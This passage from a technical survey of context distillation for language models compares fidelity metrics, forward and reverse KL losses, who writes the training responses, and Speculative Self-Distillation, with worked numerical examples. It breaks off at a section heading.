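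An operator who only wants correct answers needs only the task score, which is easy to measure and doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities. If the student's score differs from the teacher's by more than sampling noise, the student isn't a perfect copy, but a matching score doesn't establish that it is a good one.

### Gap recovered

A student's score means little without knowing how much the context was worth. Gap recovered puts the score on a scale from the unprompted base model to the prompted teacher:

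$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}$$

The table applies this to scores from earlier sections. The first row covers the Prompt Baking experiments' news item about the arrest, and the other rows cover medical questions for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Student | Base | Teacher | Student's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baked news item | 5 | 65 | 55 | 83% |
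| OPCD, Microsoft paper | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 218% |
| Off-policy baseline, Microsoft paper | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 179% |
| OPCD, Wang and colleagues | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 84% |

Stanton and colleagues point out that a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it. A result of 218% therefore does not indicate more faithful copying than 83%. The OPCD student may well be the more useful model, but if its lead over the teacher is real, it has not copied the teacher exactly.

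The 218% figure is also very uncertain, because the denominator is only 3.8 points. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* used 500 medical test questions, so the teacher's score has a standard error of 2 points. If the teacher had scored two points higher, the student would have recovered 143% of the gap, and if two points lower, 461%. Wang and colleagues' student had nearly the same score but recovered only 84%, mainly because their better prompt made the gap larger.

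The ratio becomes useless when the context barely affects the score. On ASDiv, one of the maths benchmarks in Prompt Baking, the worked examples changed the score by 0.2 points. If that change was a gain, a student scoring one point below the teacher would have recovered −400% of the gap. Researchers who report the ratio should also give the three scores used to calculate it.

### Top-1 agreement

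Agreement compares the two models item by item. For $n$ items, top-1 agreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v p_T(v \mid c,x_i) = \arg\max_v p_S(v \mid x_i)\Big]$$

which is the share of items where both models have the same most probable output. For a language model, an item can be a single next token or, more loosely, the final answer to a question. Unlike a task score, agreement detects when the models make different mistakes.

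Top-1 agreement ignores how confident the models are. Suppose the teacher gives "refund" a probability of 0.51 and "exchange" 0.49. A student that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 counts as disagreeing, although its forward KL from the teacher is only 0.0008 nats, while a student that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 counts as agreeing with a forward KL of 1.57 nats.

Accurate models also agree with each other because they are often right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained classifiers with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. Although neither of the weaker two is a copy of the strongest, the middle one must agree with it on at least 70% of items, while the weakest can agree with it on at most 60%.

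A student can agree with its teacher without having learned anything specific to that teacher. One way to account for this is to train a second teacher independently, distill a control student from it by the same procedure, and measure how often the control agrees with the first teacher. Only agreement above the control's level is evidence that the original student learned something specific to its teacher.

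In context distillation, the control could be a student distilled from a different prompt for the same task, such as another set of worked examples. If the control agrees with the original prompted teacher as often as the main student does, the agreement probably comes from both students getting better at the task. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar control for test scores by giving the teacher skill cards from other problems.

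### KL on whose prefixes?

Stanton and colleagues also measured the average predictive KL, which takes the models' confidence into account. Their classifiers produce one distribution over labels for each input, but a language model produces a distribution at every position, so the result depends on where the prefixes come from. Yu and colleagues compute the per-token average with the same formula for teacher and student responses, but it can give very different numbers for the two.

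Take the student that outputs "13 days" in 30% of its replies where the teacher outputs "30 days" 99.9% of the time. Suppose the KL over the rest of the reply is 0.01 nats after "30" and 3 nats after "13". The average is then $0.999 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 3 \approx 0.013$ nats on the teacher's prefixes and $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 3 \approx 0.91$ nats on the student's, about seventy times as much.

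A low average KL on the student's prefixes can be misleading too. Suppose that at some point in a reply, the teacher would start a sentence about the product recall with probability 0.9, and the student never does. The reverse KL at that position is about 2.3 nats. But once the student has begun a different sentence, the teacher may well continue it in the same way. If so, the average over a 100-token reply is only 0.023 nats per token, even though the student has left out the recall, which the customer needed to know about. Reporting the largest differences alongside the average would expose this.

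*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares a teacher model with a student that had learned to reason from it. The two models' probabilities differed least on the student's own responses to test questions, more on the training data, and slightly more still on the teacher's responses to test questions. The paper interprets this as close alignment when the student generates its own text. That may be partly right, but a student's own text consists mostly of tokens to which the student assigns high probability, and two models often agree on predictable text.

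*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses two training objectives, forward KL on the teacher's prefixes and reverse KL on the student's. Each one, summed over tokens, gives a KL between the models' distributions over whole responses. Forward KL on the student's prefixes and reverse KL on the teacher's do not, but they can still show where the models differ.

Truncation can also distort the measurement. A reverse KL summed over only the student's most probable tokens, as in the OPCD loss, isn't a true divergence and can be negative. If the kept tokens have the same relative probabilities in both models but total 0.90 for the student and 0.99 for the teacher, the sum is $0.90 \times \ln(0.90/0.99) \approx -0.086$. Adding one category for all other tokens raises the sum to 0.144.

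### What a small KL guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL into a limit on how differently two models can behave:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. An event can be anything one could check in a response, such as whether it offers a refund. The inequality holds for either direction of KL, with KL measured in nats.

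In the first section's example, student A has a forward KL of 0.32 nats, so no event can differ in probability by more than 0.40. The actual maximum is 0.31, for the greeting "Yo". For whole responses, the guarantee weakens quickly:

| KL per response (nats) | Average per token over 300 tokens | Largest possible difference in any event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000017 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 0.000067 | 10 percentage points |
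| 0.5 | 0.0017 | 50 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.0067 | 100 percentage points |

At 2 nats, which is less than 0.01 nats per token here, the inequality already guarantees nothing.

Giving a correct answer is also an event, so a small enough KL guarantees similar test scores, but the converse doesn't hold. The guarantee covers only the average over all customers, so the student can still get rare questions, such as those about the recall, entirely wrong. It also applies only to responses sampled at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, the student above that gives "refund" probability 0.49 and "exchange" 0.51 writes a different word from the teacher every time, despite a KL of 0.0008 nats.

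A large KL, however, doesn't prove that the models behave differently in a way that matters. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) measured the KL between an open model's responses to an original prompt and its responses to another prompt. They chose KL partly because of Pinsker's inequality. They estimated the KL by sampling responses to the original prompt and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave those responses under each prompt.

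One original prompt asked for an opinion on problems that could arise from using AI. After reading 100 of the responses, GPT-4 guessed that the prompt was "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?" Most people would consider the two questions nearly the same, but the KL between their response distributions was 14.0, far too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound. Across five examples in the paper, GPT-4's guesses had KLs of 12.9 to 19.4, while garbled strings that an algorithm had optimised to produce similar responses had KLs of only 1.6 to 4.4. A person can therefore find two prompts equivalent when the model's response distributions differ considerably, or find them different when the distributions are similar.

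### Correlation of response likelihoods

Bhargava and colleagues reported a high $r^2$ between the log-likelihoods of their baked models and those of the prompted teachers. This shows that student and teacher rank responses similarly, but if $r^2$ is a squared correlation, it does not show that their likelihoods are close.

Suppose the teacher gives four responses log-likelihoods of −20, −40, −60 and −80, and the student gives them −30, −60, −90 and −120. The correlation is 1, but the coefficient of determination, which penalises errors in the student's values, is −0.5. The average difference between the log-likelihoods is 25 nats, which estimates the forward KL if the responses came from the teacher.

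Differences in response length alone can produce a high correlation, since longer responses usually have lower log-likelihoods under any model. This may be why one of the two correlations reported for the unprompted model was already 0.69 before baking. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens would remove much of this effect.

### Comparing answers and text

When the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, researchers must compare samples. For questions with short answers, they can sample many responses to each question from both models and compare how often each answer appears. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each question. The latter averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint, so it stays finite even when one model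 never gives an answer that the other does.

Comparing how often the teacher and student give each answer can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. If the teacher answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the student answers A 60% of the time and C 40%, both are 60% accurate when A is correct, but the total variation distance between their answer distributions is 0.4. Comparing final answers doesn't show whether the models reached them by similar reasoning.

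Text-overlap scores such as BLEU compare the wording of whole responses, so they penalise a student that gives the teacher's advice in different words. They can also reward a student for becoming less varied, which is a failure to copy if the teacher's outputs were diverse. In *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025), which measures fidelity with the overlap score ROUGE-L, some training losses gave higher overlap than reverse KL but less diverse outputs.

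A human or model judge can recognise similar behaviour in different words, but the result depends on what the judge is asked. Askell and colleagues asked contractors which reply was better, but two models can split such votes evenly while behaving quite differently. Melamed and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original prompt, from 1 to 3. A response can score 3 without resembling anything the model would have written for that prompt.

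The judge's instructions in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) come closer to testing similarity. The judge compares how two tool-using agents reason and reply at the same stage of a task, for example whether they check the rules explicitly or break a request into steps. It counts only similarities that the agents' instructions don't require, because the aim is to detect whether one model was distilled from the other. For context distillation, a judge would mainly need to check whether the student follows the teacher's instructions without seeing them. Similarities that the instructions don't require are still worth rating separately, since the teacher's tone and habits are also part of the behaviour.

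### Why fidelity stayed imperfect

Stanton and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers. In many experiments the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible in principle. With a small network classifying handwritten digits, the student and teacher chose the same label for over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest training set. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As the training set grew, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate.

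Text classifiers that labelled film reviews as positive or negative also copied their teachers imperfectly. Some of these teachers averaged the predictions of several networks.

| Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 0.064 |
| 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |

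In the first row, the student's and teacher's accuracies differ by one point, but the models disagree on 13.5% of reviews. Because there are only two labels, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. So the student was right and the teacher wrong on about 7.3% of reviews, and the reverse was true on about 6.3%.

Limited capacity could not be the main cause of the mismatch, since a student with the same design as its teacher also failed to match it. More varied training images helped only a little, and the best method reached 86% agreement with a teacher made up of five networks. Control students distilled from an independent teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

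The main cause was optimisation. The students did not fully match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. One student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data and on only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a weighted average of the teacher's final weights and random weights. The student settled on a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the average, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

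A context-distilled student usually starts from exactly the teacher's weights, so it should have less trouble of this kind. But there may be no nearby weights that perfectly reproduce the prompted teacher without the prompt, whereas in Stanton and colleagues' experiment the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution nearby.

### Do more faithful students perform better?

Two papers from 2025 revisit this question and give partly different answers. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) trained student language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to imitate larger teacher models. They measured how often the student's final answer matched the teacher's and used BLEU to compare the two models' written reasoning.

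Students that agreed more with their teachers tended to perform worse on all six maths benchmarks, with rank correlations from −0.09 to −0.63, but only two of these correlations were statistically significant. On common-sense questions the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. Similarity of reasoning between student and teacher was also unrelated to performance. Adding heavy random noise to the teacher's logits cut one student's maths score from 56% to 6%, so the students still depended on the teacher.

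These correlations pool students of different sizes, and Ramesh and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers, so size could produce or hide a relationship between agreement and performance. The results show that a high score does not imply faithful copying, but they do not rule out that making a given student more faithful would improve its performance.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, varied the amount of training data and trained two students on each amount, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the correct labels. For image classifiers of the same design as their teachers, the increase in agreement with the teacher from distillation correlated strongly with the increase in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% with a tenth of the data, but added only two points with all of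 it.

Even so, no student reached 100% agreement. In further tests with up to twenty times the teacher's training data, agreement on training and test images converged to the same value, still below 100%. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the training settings for these tests.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much less accurate the students were than their teachers. A student trained on a tenth of the data makes many mistakes that its teacher does not, so becoming more like the teacher also makes it more accurate. Once the two are about equally accurate, becoming more similar can mean copying the teacher's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. More faithful students of a single network were less accurate, but more faithful students of a better teacher made of three networks were slightly more accurate.

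Copying also helps when the teacher's uncertainty is the useful information. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), a student learns to predict how much a model's answers to a question will vary, which helps detect made-up answers. Students whose ranking of 1,000 questions was closer to the teacher's detected made-up answers better.

For context distillation, this suggests that score and fidelity will rise together while the student still scores well below the prompted teacher. They can diverge when the student's score is close to the teacher's, as most students' scores were by the end of the OPCD experiments.

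### A sound protocol

Any difference measured from samples should be compared with a floor, which is the difference between independent samples from the teacher itself. If the teacher answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, two independent samples from it agree $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, so a student that agrees with the teacher 58% of the time could be a perfect copy. The floor is zero, apart from rounding errors, for a KL computed from exact probabilities.

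The unprompted base provides the ceiling, since its distance from the teacher is the whole effect of the prompt. With $D$ for the chosen distance, the share of that effect the student has picked up is

$$\frac{D_{\text{base}} - D_{\text{student}}}{D_{\text{base}} - D_{\text{floor}}}$$

If the base disagrees with the teacher's samples 70% of the time, the student 49%, and the teacher disagrees with its own samples 42% of the time, the share is (70 − 49)/(70 − 42), or 75%. Unlike gap recovered, this ratio does not rise merely because a student outscores its teacher. A negative value means that training moved the student further from the teacher.

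Sample agreement can still exceed 100% when it is divided by the teacher's agreement with itself. If the teacher answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, two of its samples agree 58% of the time, while a student that always answers A agrees with the teacher 70% of the time. Comparing the answer distributions reveals the difference, giving a total variation distance of 0.3 because the student never answers B.

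Researchers should compare the models on prefixes from both the teacher and the student, and report the results separately. They should state the temperature and other decoding settings, the maximum response length, any truncation of the vocabulary, and whether a KL is a sum or a per-token average. Repeating the training several times shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Researchers should choose the checkpoint using separate validation data, not the test score.

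The test inputs must be new to the student, and a random sample of ordinary inputs is not enough. If one customer in a hundred asks about the product recall, 200 random messages will contain about two such questions. To find out whether the student learned the rule, the shop would need to collect perhaps a hundred recall questions and report those results separately. It should do the same for questions that its instructions should not affect.

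## Which choice makes the difference: who writes the responses or how they are scored

On-policy methods such as OPCD usually change both which model writes the responses and the direction of the KL, so either change could explain why they beat an off-policy baseline. It matters which one does, because student-written responses require generating new text throughout training, while switching the KL direction adds almost no compute if the full distributions are available.

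Experiments that vary the two choices separately suggest that they interact. Forward KL works fairly well whoever writes the responses, but the results of reverse KL depend heavily on who writes them. When the student writes the responses and is trained with reverse KL, it can fail to learn an instruction at all.

### The four combinations

In the return-period example, the teacher gives "30" and "13" probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, while the student gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose that the two models continue identically after "30", and that after "13" the token-level KLs over the rest of the reply add up to 3 nats in either direction. The same two models then have four different losses:

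| | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the responses | 0.35 nats (equals the forward KL between whole responses) | 1.47 nats (equals neither) |
| Student writes the responses | 1.25 nats (equals neither) | 2.36 nats (equals the reverse KL between whole responses) |

Switching from forward to reverse KL raises the penalty for the number itself from 0.35 to 1.46 nats. Using the student's responses instead of the teacher's gives more weight to the text after "13", because the student writes that number in 30% of its replies and the teacher in 0.1%.

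The chain rule splits the KL between whole responses into a sum of per-token KLs, with prefixes sampled from the teacher for forward KL and from the student for reverse KL. The other two combinations, forward KL on the student's prefixes and reverse KL on the teacher's, sample the prefix from one model and average the next token over the other, so their sums are not KLs between the two models' responses. They can still be used as losses because they are never negative and are zero when the student copies the teacher perfectly.

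The chain rule doesn't show which combination trains best. In practice it often doesn't hold exactly for the matched pairs, because dividing each response's loss by its length gives the tokens of short responses more weight, as Piskorz and colleagues point out.

### Varying one choice at a time

Piskorz and colleagues trained students in all four combinations, using the full vocabulary and otherwise nearly identical settings. Their main experiments distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into one with 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They first trained a separate teacher for each task. They then trained each combination three times at each of two learning rates (the size of the update steps).

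Averaged over the three tasks, the best result was 72% with student-written responses and 73% with teacher-written ones. Forward KL scored 71% to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The averages hide some variation, which is visible in the accuracies on the medical questions:

| Responses | KL | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Forward | 68.2% | 62.8% |
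| Teacher's | Reverse | 5.7% | 46.0% |
| Student's | Forward | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Student's | Reverse | 69.3% | 59.3% |

At the lower learning rate, three of the combinations scored within about two points of each other, while reverse KL on the teacher's responses failed almost completely. Someone comparing only the two usual pairings would see 68.2% and 69.3% and could conclude that neither choice matters. Forward KL was also less robust on these questions than the overall averages imply, since its scores fell by 5 to 11 points at the higher learning rate.

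The researchers had the teacher write at a temperature of 0.5. When they raised it to 1, reverse KL's score on the teacher's responses rose from 5.7% to 27.0% at the lower learning rate, though its results varied a lot between runs. Forward KL's score barely changed, from 68.2% to 68.0%. They also sampled responses from blends of the two models, ranging from text that exaggerated the teacher's preferences to text that exaggerated the student's. On Countdown, forward KL stayed above 80% throughout. Reverse KL at the lower learning rate did well on student-like text and badly on teacher-like text.

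The gradients help explain this. The forward-KL gradient for a token's logit, $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$, always lies between −1 and 1. Piskorz and colleagues proved that, as long as the logits respond to the weights at a bounded rate, a small change in who writes the responses can therefore change the average update only slightly. Reverse KL has no such guarantee. If the student gives two tokens 0.5 each and the teacher gives them $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the size of the reverse-KL gradient for each logit is

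$$\frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$ it is about 3.5, while the forward-KL gradient is 0.5. A few such prefixes can dominate an update. The experiments limited this by capping the overall size of the gradient, and when the researchers removed the cap, reverse KL got much worse while forward KL still worked, particularly on the teacher's responses.

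Forgetting, the loss of the student's earlier abilities, depended more on the learning rate than on either choice. The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Student-written responses had a consistent advantage only on harder puzzles. With either direction of KL, students trained on three-number puzzles solved roughly 10 to 15% more four-number puzzles when they had learned from their own responses.

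These results come from ordinary distillation, where the teacher is a larger model with extra training. At the start, the tokens in the student's responses had an average probability of about 80% under the student and about 20% under the teacher. A teacher that differs from the student only by its prompt will usually assign the student's text a much higher probability than that. Piskorz and colleagues proved that reverse KL also has bounded gradients when the ratios between the two models' probabilities are bounded, so it should be more stable with a prompt that changes the model mildly. That would fit OPCD's successful training with reverse KL. But a prompt that introduces a new name or contains the full solution to a problem can still produce extreme ratios at a few tokens.

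### An instruction that only one combination missed

One experiment by Piskorz and colleagues comes closer to context distillation. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. For each science question, its prompt included a worked answer and an instruction to reason only in Spanish. The students, with 1.5 billion parameters, received only the question. After training, GPT-5 checked whether each of 1,000 responses per student was mainly in Spanish.

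Three of the four combinations transferred the Spanish almost completely, but the student trained with reverse KL on its own responses kept answering in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once a response has started in English, the teacher gives a fairly high probability to continuing in English despite its instruction. Reverse KL is then already low on English text, so training does little to move the student toward Spanish words, which it almost never produces.

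The paper presents this as a possible advantage, since it would protect a student from picking up a teacher's irrelevant habits. In context distillation it is a failure, because the student is supposed to learn the instruction. Changing either the KL direction or the source of the responses was enough to transfer the Spanish, so the failure comes from the combination. The same combination also failed to teach the student its new name in the EdgeRunner experiment. But the Spanish test had only one run per condition, and its teacher was twice the student's size, so it needs repeating with more runs and a teacher that differs from the student only by its prompt.

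### Forward KL on the student's own responses

Forward KL on student-written responses trains the student on its own prefixes and pushes it strongly towards tokens it rarely writes. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used it to train small models on open-ended health and science questions. The teacher was a larger model that saw the question and a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer and the points for each, while the student saw only the question. The loss used the teacher's 256 most probable tokens at each position.

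On one set of science questions, they compared this loss with reverse KL, keeping the student, teacher, data and random seed the same. Forward KL had higher rubric scores at most checkpoints and higher entropy at every checkpoint. However, the two versions also estimated their gradients differently. The reverse-KL version used only one token $y$ per position, drawn from the student, and an estimator known as $k_3$:

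$$k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r, \qquad r = \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

Averaged over the student's tokens, this equals the reverse KL. But training uses the derivative, and the researchers differentiated the expression directly. With the sampled token held fixed, the derivative is $(1-r)\,\nabla \ln p_S(y)$. Averaging it over the student's tokens gives

$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\nabla \ln p_S(v)$$

which is the gradient of forward KL. If the software did exactly this, both versions pushed the student in the same direction on average, apart from the truncation to 256 tokens, and one of them did so with far more noise.

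The noise can be extreme. For "Edge" in the EdgeRunner example, $r$ is 900,000. The average gradient for "Edge" is −0.9, the same as with exact forward KL, but nearly all of it comes from one draw in a million, which would cause an enormous update. The student learns almost nothing about the name from the other draws. The comparison is therefore better evidence for computing the loss over many tokens than for preferring one KL direction.

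Wang, Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned students on responses that the same teachers wrote while seeing the rubric. Students trained with forward KL on their own responses scored higher in six of seven comparisons, for example 0.594 against 0.540 on research questions with a 3-billion-parameter student. Both methods correspond to forward KL, so the direction of the KL can't explain the difference. But fine-tuning used only the teacher's text, while the other method used its probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses. The rubric also changed with every question, so this differs from distilling one fixed prompt.

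Piskorz and colleagues found a risk in this combination. In the first 10 to 20 steps, their students began to write largely incoherent text. Given that text, both teacher and student assigned nearly equal probability to every token in the vocabulary, so forward KL was low. The students recovered, and after 50 steps they averaged 37% on the science questions and 56% on the medical ones when sampled at temperature 0.5. In a small check with 20 science questions, accuracy still fell sharply at temperature 1. Because KL on the student's own prefixes can be low when the text is meaningless, developers should also read some of the responses. A teacher that is a prompted copy of the student may be less prone to this problem because it starts much closer to the student, but these experiments did not test one.

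### Several contexts for one input

The KL direction also determines what the student should learn when the same input appears with different contexts. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* analyses a student that learns from several teachers at once and minimises its average KL from them. Write $p_i$ for the distribution of teacher $i$ over responses and $w_i$ for that teacher's share of the training data for the input. The best possible student is then

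$$p_S(y) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(y) \;\text{ with forward KL,} \qquad p_S(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i} \;\text{ with reverse KL}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Forward KL gives an arithmetic average and reverse KL a normalised geometric average.

Suppose the shop has two versions of its instructions, used equally often, and the response is a single word, "refund" or "exchange". The teacher gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the first version, and 0.5 and 0.5 under the second. The arithmetic average is (0.70, 0.30). The normalized geometric average is (0.75, 0.25), which comes from computing $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.671$ and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.224$ and dividing each by their sum.

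Reverse KL therefore keeps more of a confident teacher's preference when the other teacher has no preference. The paper suggests this could help explain why on-policy distillation forgets less. But under reverse KL, one teacher can also sharply reduce a response's probability in the average by assigning it a very low one. If the probability of "refund" under the second version of the instructions were 0.001, the arithmetic average would still be 0.45, while the geometric average would be only 0.09.

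When a student is trained on longer responses with forward KL, the weight it should give each version depends on who writes the responses. If the teachers write them, a response that starts with "refund" came from the first version with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. The student should therefore give the first version more weight in the rest of the response, so its replies can stay consistent with one version. If the student writes the responses without seeing either version, its words don't indicate which version the teacher will use to score them. Both versions then keep a weight of 50% at every position, so a reply that began under one policy may continue under the other.

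This case arises in context distillation whenever the context varies and the input doesn't reveal which context applies. For example, the teacher may see a random selection of worked examples each time, as in one experiment by Snell and colleagues, or the instructions may differ between users who ask the same question. With one fixed system prompt, each input has only one teacher distribution, so forward and reverse KL have the same ideal student, which matches that distribution.

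An exception arises when training also penalises the student for moving away from the original model. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* treats the original model as a second teacher in that case. In the EdgeRunner example, weighting the prompted and original models equally would give "Edge" a probability of 45% with forward KL and 0.3% with reverse KL. With reverse KL, a penalty that seems harmless for general skills could therefore keep the student from learning a new name.

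*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) deliberately averages the student's and teacher's predictions, giving the teacher more weight where the student is unsure of the next token. It tries both arithmetic and geometric averages. The best weighting depended on how the responses were produced. Where the student's entropy was a quarter of its maximum, the preferred rule gave the teacher a weight of 71% for fine-tuning on text sampled beforehand from the average, but 6% for forward KL on the student's responses. This is further evidence that a loss that suits one source of responses may not suit another. However, the first setting started from instruction-tuned students and the second from base models, and the teachers were larger models rather than prompted copies of the students.

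### Letting the teacher write only where it disagrees

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested how the source of the responses affects context distillation proper, where teacher and student start from the same weights. The three methods that matched probabilities all used forward KL, so they differed mainly in who wrote the responses. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on undergraduate chemistry questions. The model scored 34.2% before training.

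| Training | Accuracy | Change on six general benchmarks | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 65.0% | −6.64 | 1.82 |
| Forward KL, teacher's responses | 65.3% | −6.65 | 1.82 |
| Forward KL, student's responses | 71.0% | −4.47 | 2.84 |
| Speculative Self-Distillation | 73.5% | −1.38 | 2.20 |

Student-written responses added 5.7 points with the KL direction held constant. Yu and colleagues' logic experiments, which also used forward KL throughout, favoured the student's responses too. Piskorz and colleagues, however, found no consistent difference. The advantage depends on the task. On questions about a fictional company's internal document, with a 4-billion-parameter model, off-policy training ended close to Speculative Self-Distillation, which finished slightly below on-policy training. Matching the teacher's full probabilities instead of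 its text made almost no difference to accuracy on the chemistry questions. The study has no reverse-KL version, so we can't tell from it whether who writes the responses matters more than how they are scored.

On questions about recent natural disasters, on-policy training needed about five times as many training tokens as off-policy training to reach 78% accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher. Talaei and colleagues think on-policy training is slower because the student, without the context, soon drifts into generic text that leaves the teacher little to correct. On the chemistry questions, the forward KL per token was 3.3 times as high in the first quarter of a student-written response as in the last quarter.

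Speculative Self-Distillation builds each response from both models:

1. At each position, the student and the prompted teacher both compute their probabilities for the next token, given the response so far.
2. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher writes the next token. Otherwise, the student does.
3. When the response is complete, training applies forward KL at every position, regardless of which model wrote the token.

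With a threshold near zero, the teacher writes almost everything, which is off-policy training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so with any higher threshold the student writes everything and training is on-policy. Since the prefixes come from a mixture of the two models, the loss equals the forward KL between whole responses only when the teacher writes everything.

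This could help with behaviours the student never produces, such as mentioning the product recall. If the teacher would begin a sentence about the recall with probability 0.9 and the student never would, the divergence at that position is 0.53. If the threshold is, say, 0.3, the divergence exceeds it, so the teacher writes the next token and usually starts the sentence. The student can then practise continuing it, which it could not do in purely on-policy training. As the student learns, the divergence falls and the teacher writes fewer tokens. On the company document, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1% to 5% by the end.

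The main drawback is that both models have to run during generation. Talaei and colleagues put the teacher on a second GPU and modified the generation software, which brought the speed to about 92% of generating with the student alone. A simpler implementation would have to wait for the teacher at every token.

On the paper's three tasks, the method used 38% to 69% fewer training tokens than on-policy training, with accuracy between 1.35 points lower and 0.15 points higher. On the chemistry questions, it matched the best on-policy accuracy in about 130 minutes instead of 414. These savings compare the point where on-policy training reached its highest accuracy with the point where the new method first matched it, or with the new method's own best point if it never did. Chance largely decides where an almost flat curve peaks, so the percentages are less certain than they look. At the reported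 evaluations for three model sizes, the method scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on chemistry with 23% to 55% fewer tokens. The largest model had only one run, and the uncertainty given for the 7-billion-parameter model covers repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training.

The reduction in forgetting is also less general than the table's averages suggest. About 94% of the method's advantage over on-policy training comes from one of the six benchmarks, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. The IFEval score was 72.9 before training, 66.8 after Speculative Self-Distillation and 49.5 after on-policy training. Talaei and colleagues also chose the training settings separately for each method. If the learning rates differed, that could explain part of the gap, since Piskorz and colleagues found that learning rate affected forgetting much more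 than the source of the responses.

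## Inputs unlike the training data

The loss in context distillation is an average over the training inputs. An input that never appears in training doesn't affect the loss, so two students can have the same loss and still respond to that input very differently. The prompted teacher processes its instructions with every new message, so an instruction can affect any message it applies to, however unusual.

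A random sample often misses rare inputs. If one message in 10,000 is of a particular kind, a sample of 3,000 training messages has a $0.9999^{3000} \approx 74\%$ chance of including none. Collecting more messages helps, but not with questions that nobody asks until after training, such as those about next year's products.

### How a weight change carries over to a new input

The patch formula that Goldwaser and colleagues used shows what can go wrong. For a token with vector $z$, or $z_C$ when the context is present, the patch $\Delta W = W(z_C - z)\,z^\top/\|z\|^2$ reproduces the context's effect exactly. Now apply the same patch to a different token, with vector $u$:

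$$(W + \Delta W)\,u = Wu + \frac{z^\top u}{\|z\|^2}\,W(z_C - z)$$

The new token gets the old token's correction, scaled by the similarity of their vectors, $u$ and $z$. It gets 90% of the correction if $u$ is as long as $z$ and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, and none if the vectors are perpendicular. With the context in the prompt, the correction would instead be $W(u_C - u)$, where $u_C$ is the new token's vector with the context present. That correction could be larger, zero or in another direction.

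A patch spreads an instruction to inputs with similar internal vectors, while a prompt affects the inputs that the instruction is about. These are often the same inputs, which is why distilled students can handle new questions. When they differ, the student makes mistakes, which may be why Mazzawi and colleagues' fixed patches did badly on reworded questions.

Gradient descent changes many weight matrices at once, so a distilled student can learn a more precise condition than a single patch can express. But nothing in training favors learning that condition unless the training inputs include both cases that meet it and cases that don't.

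### Three kinds of mistake

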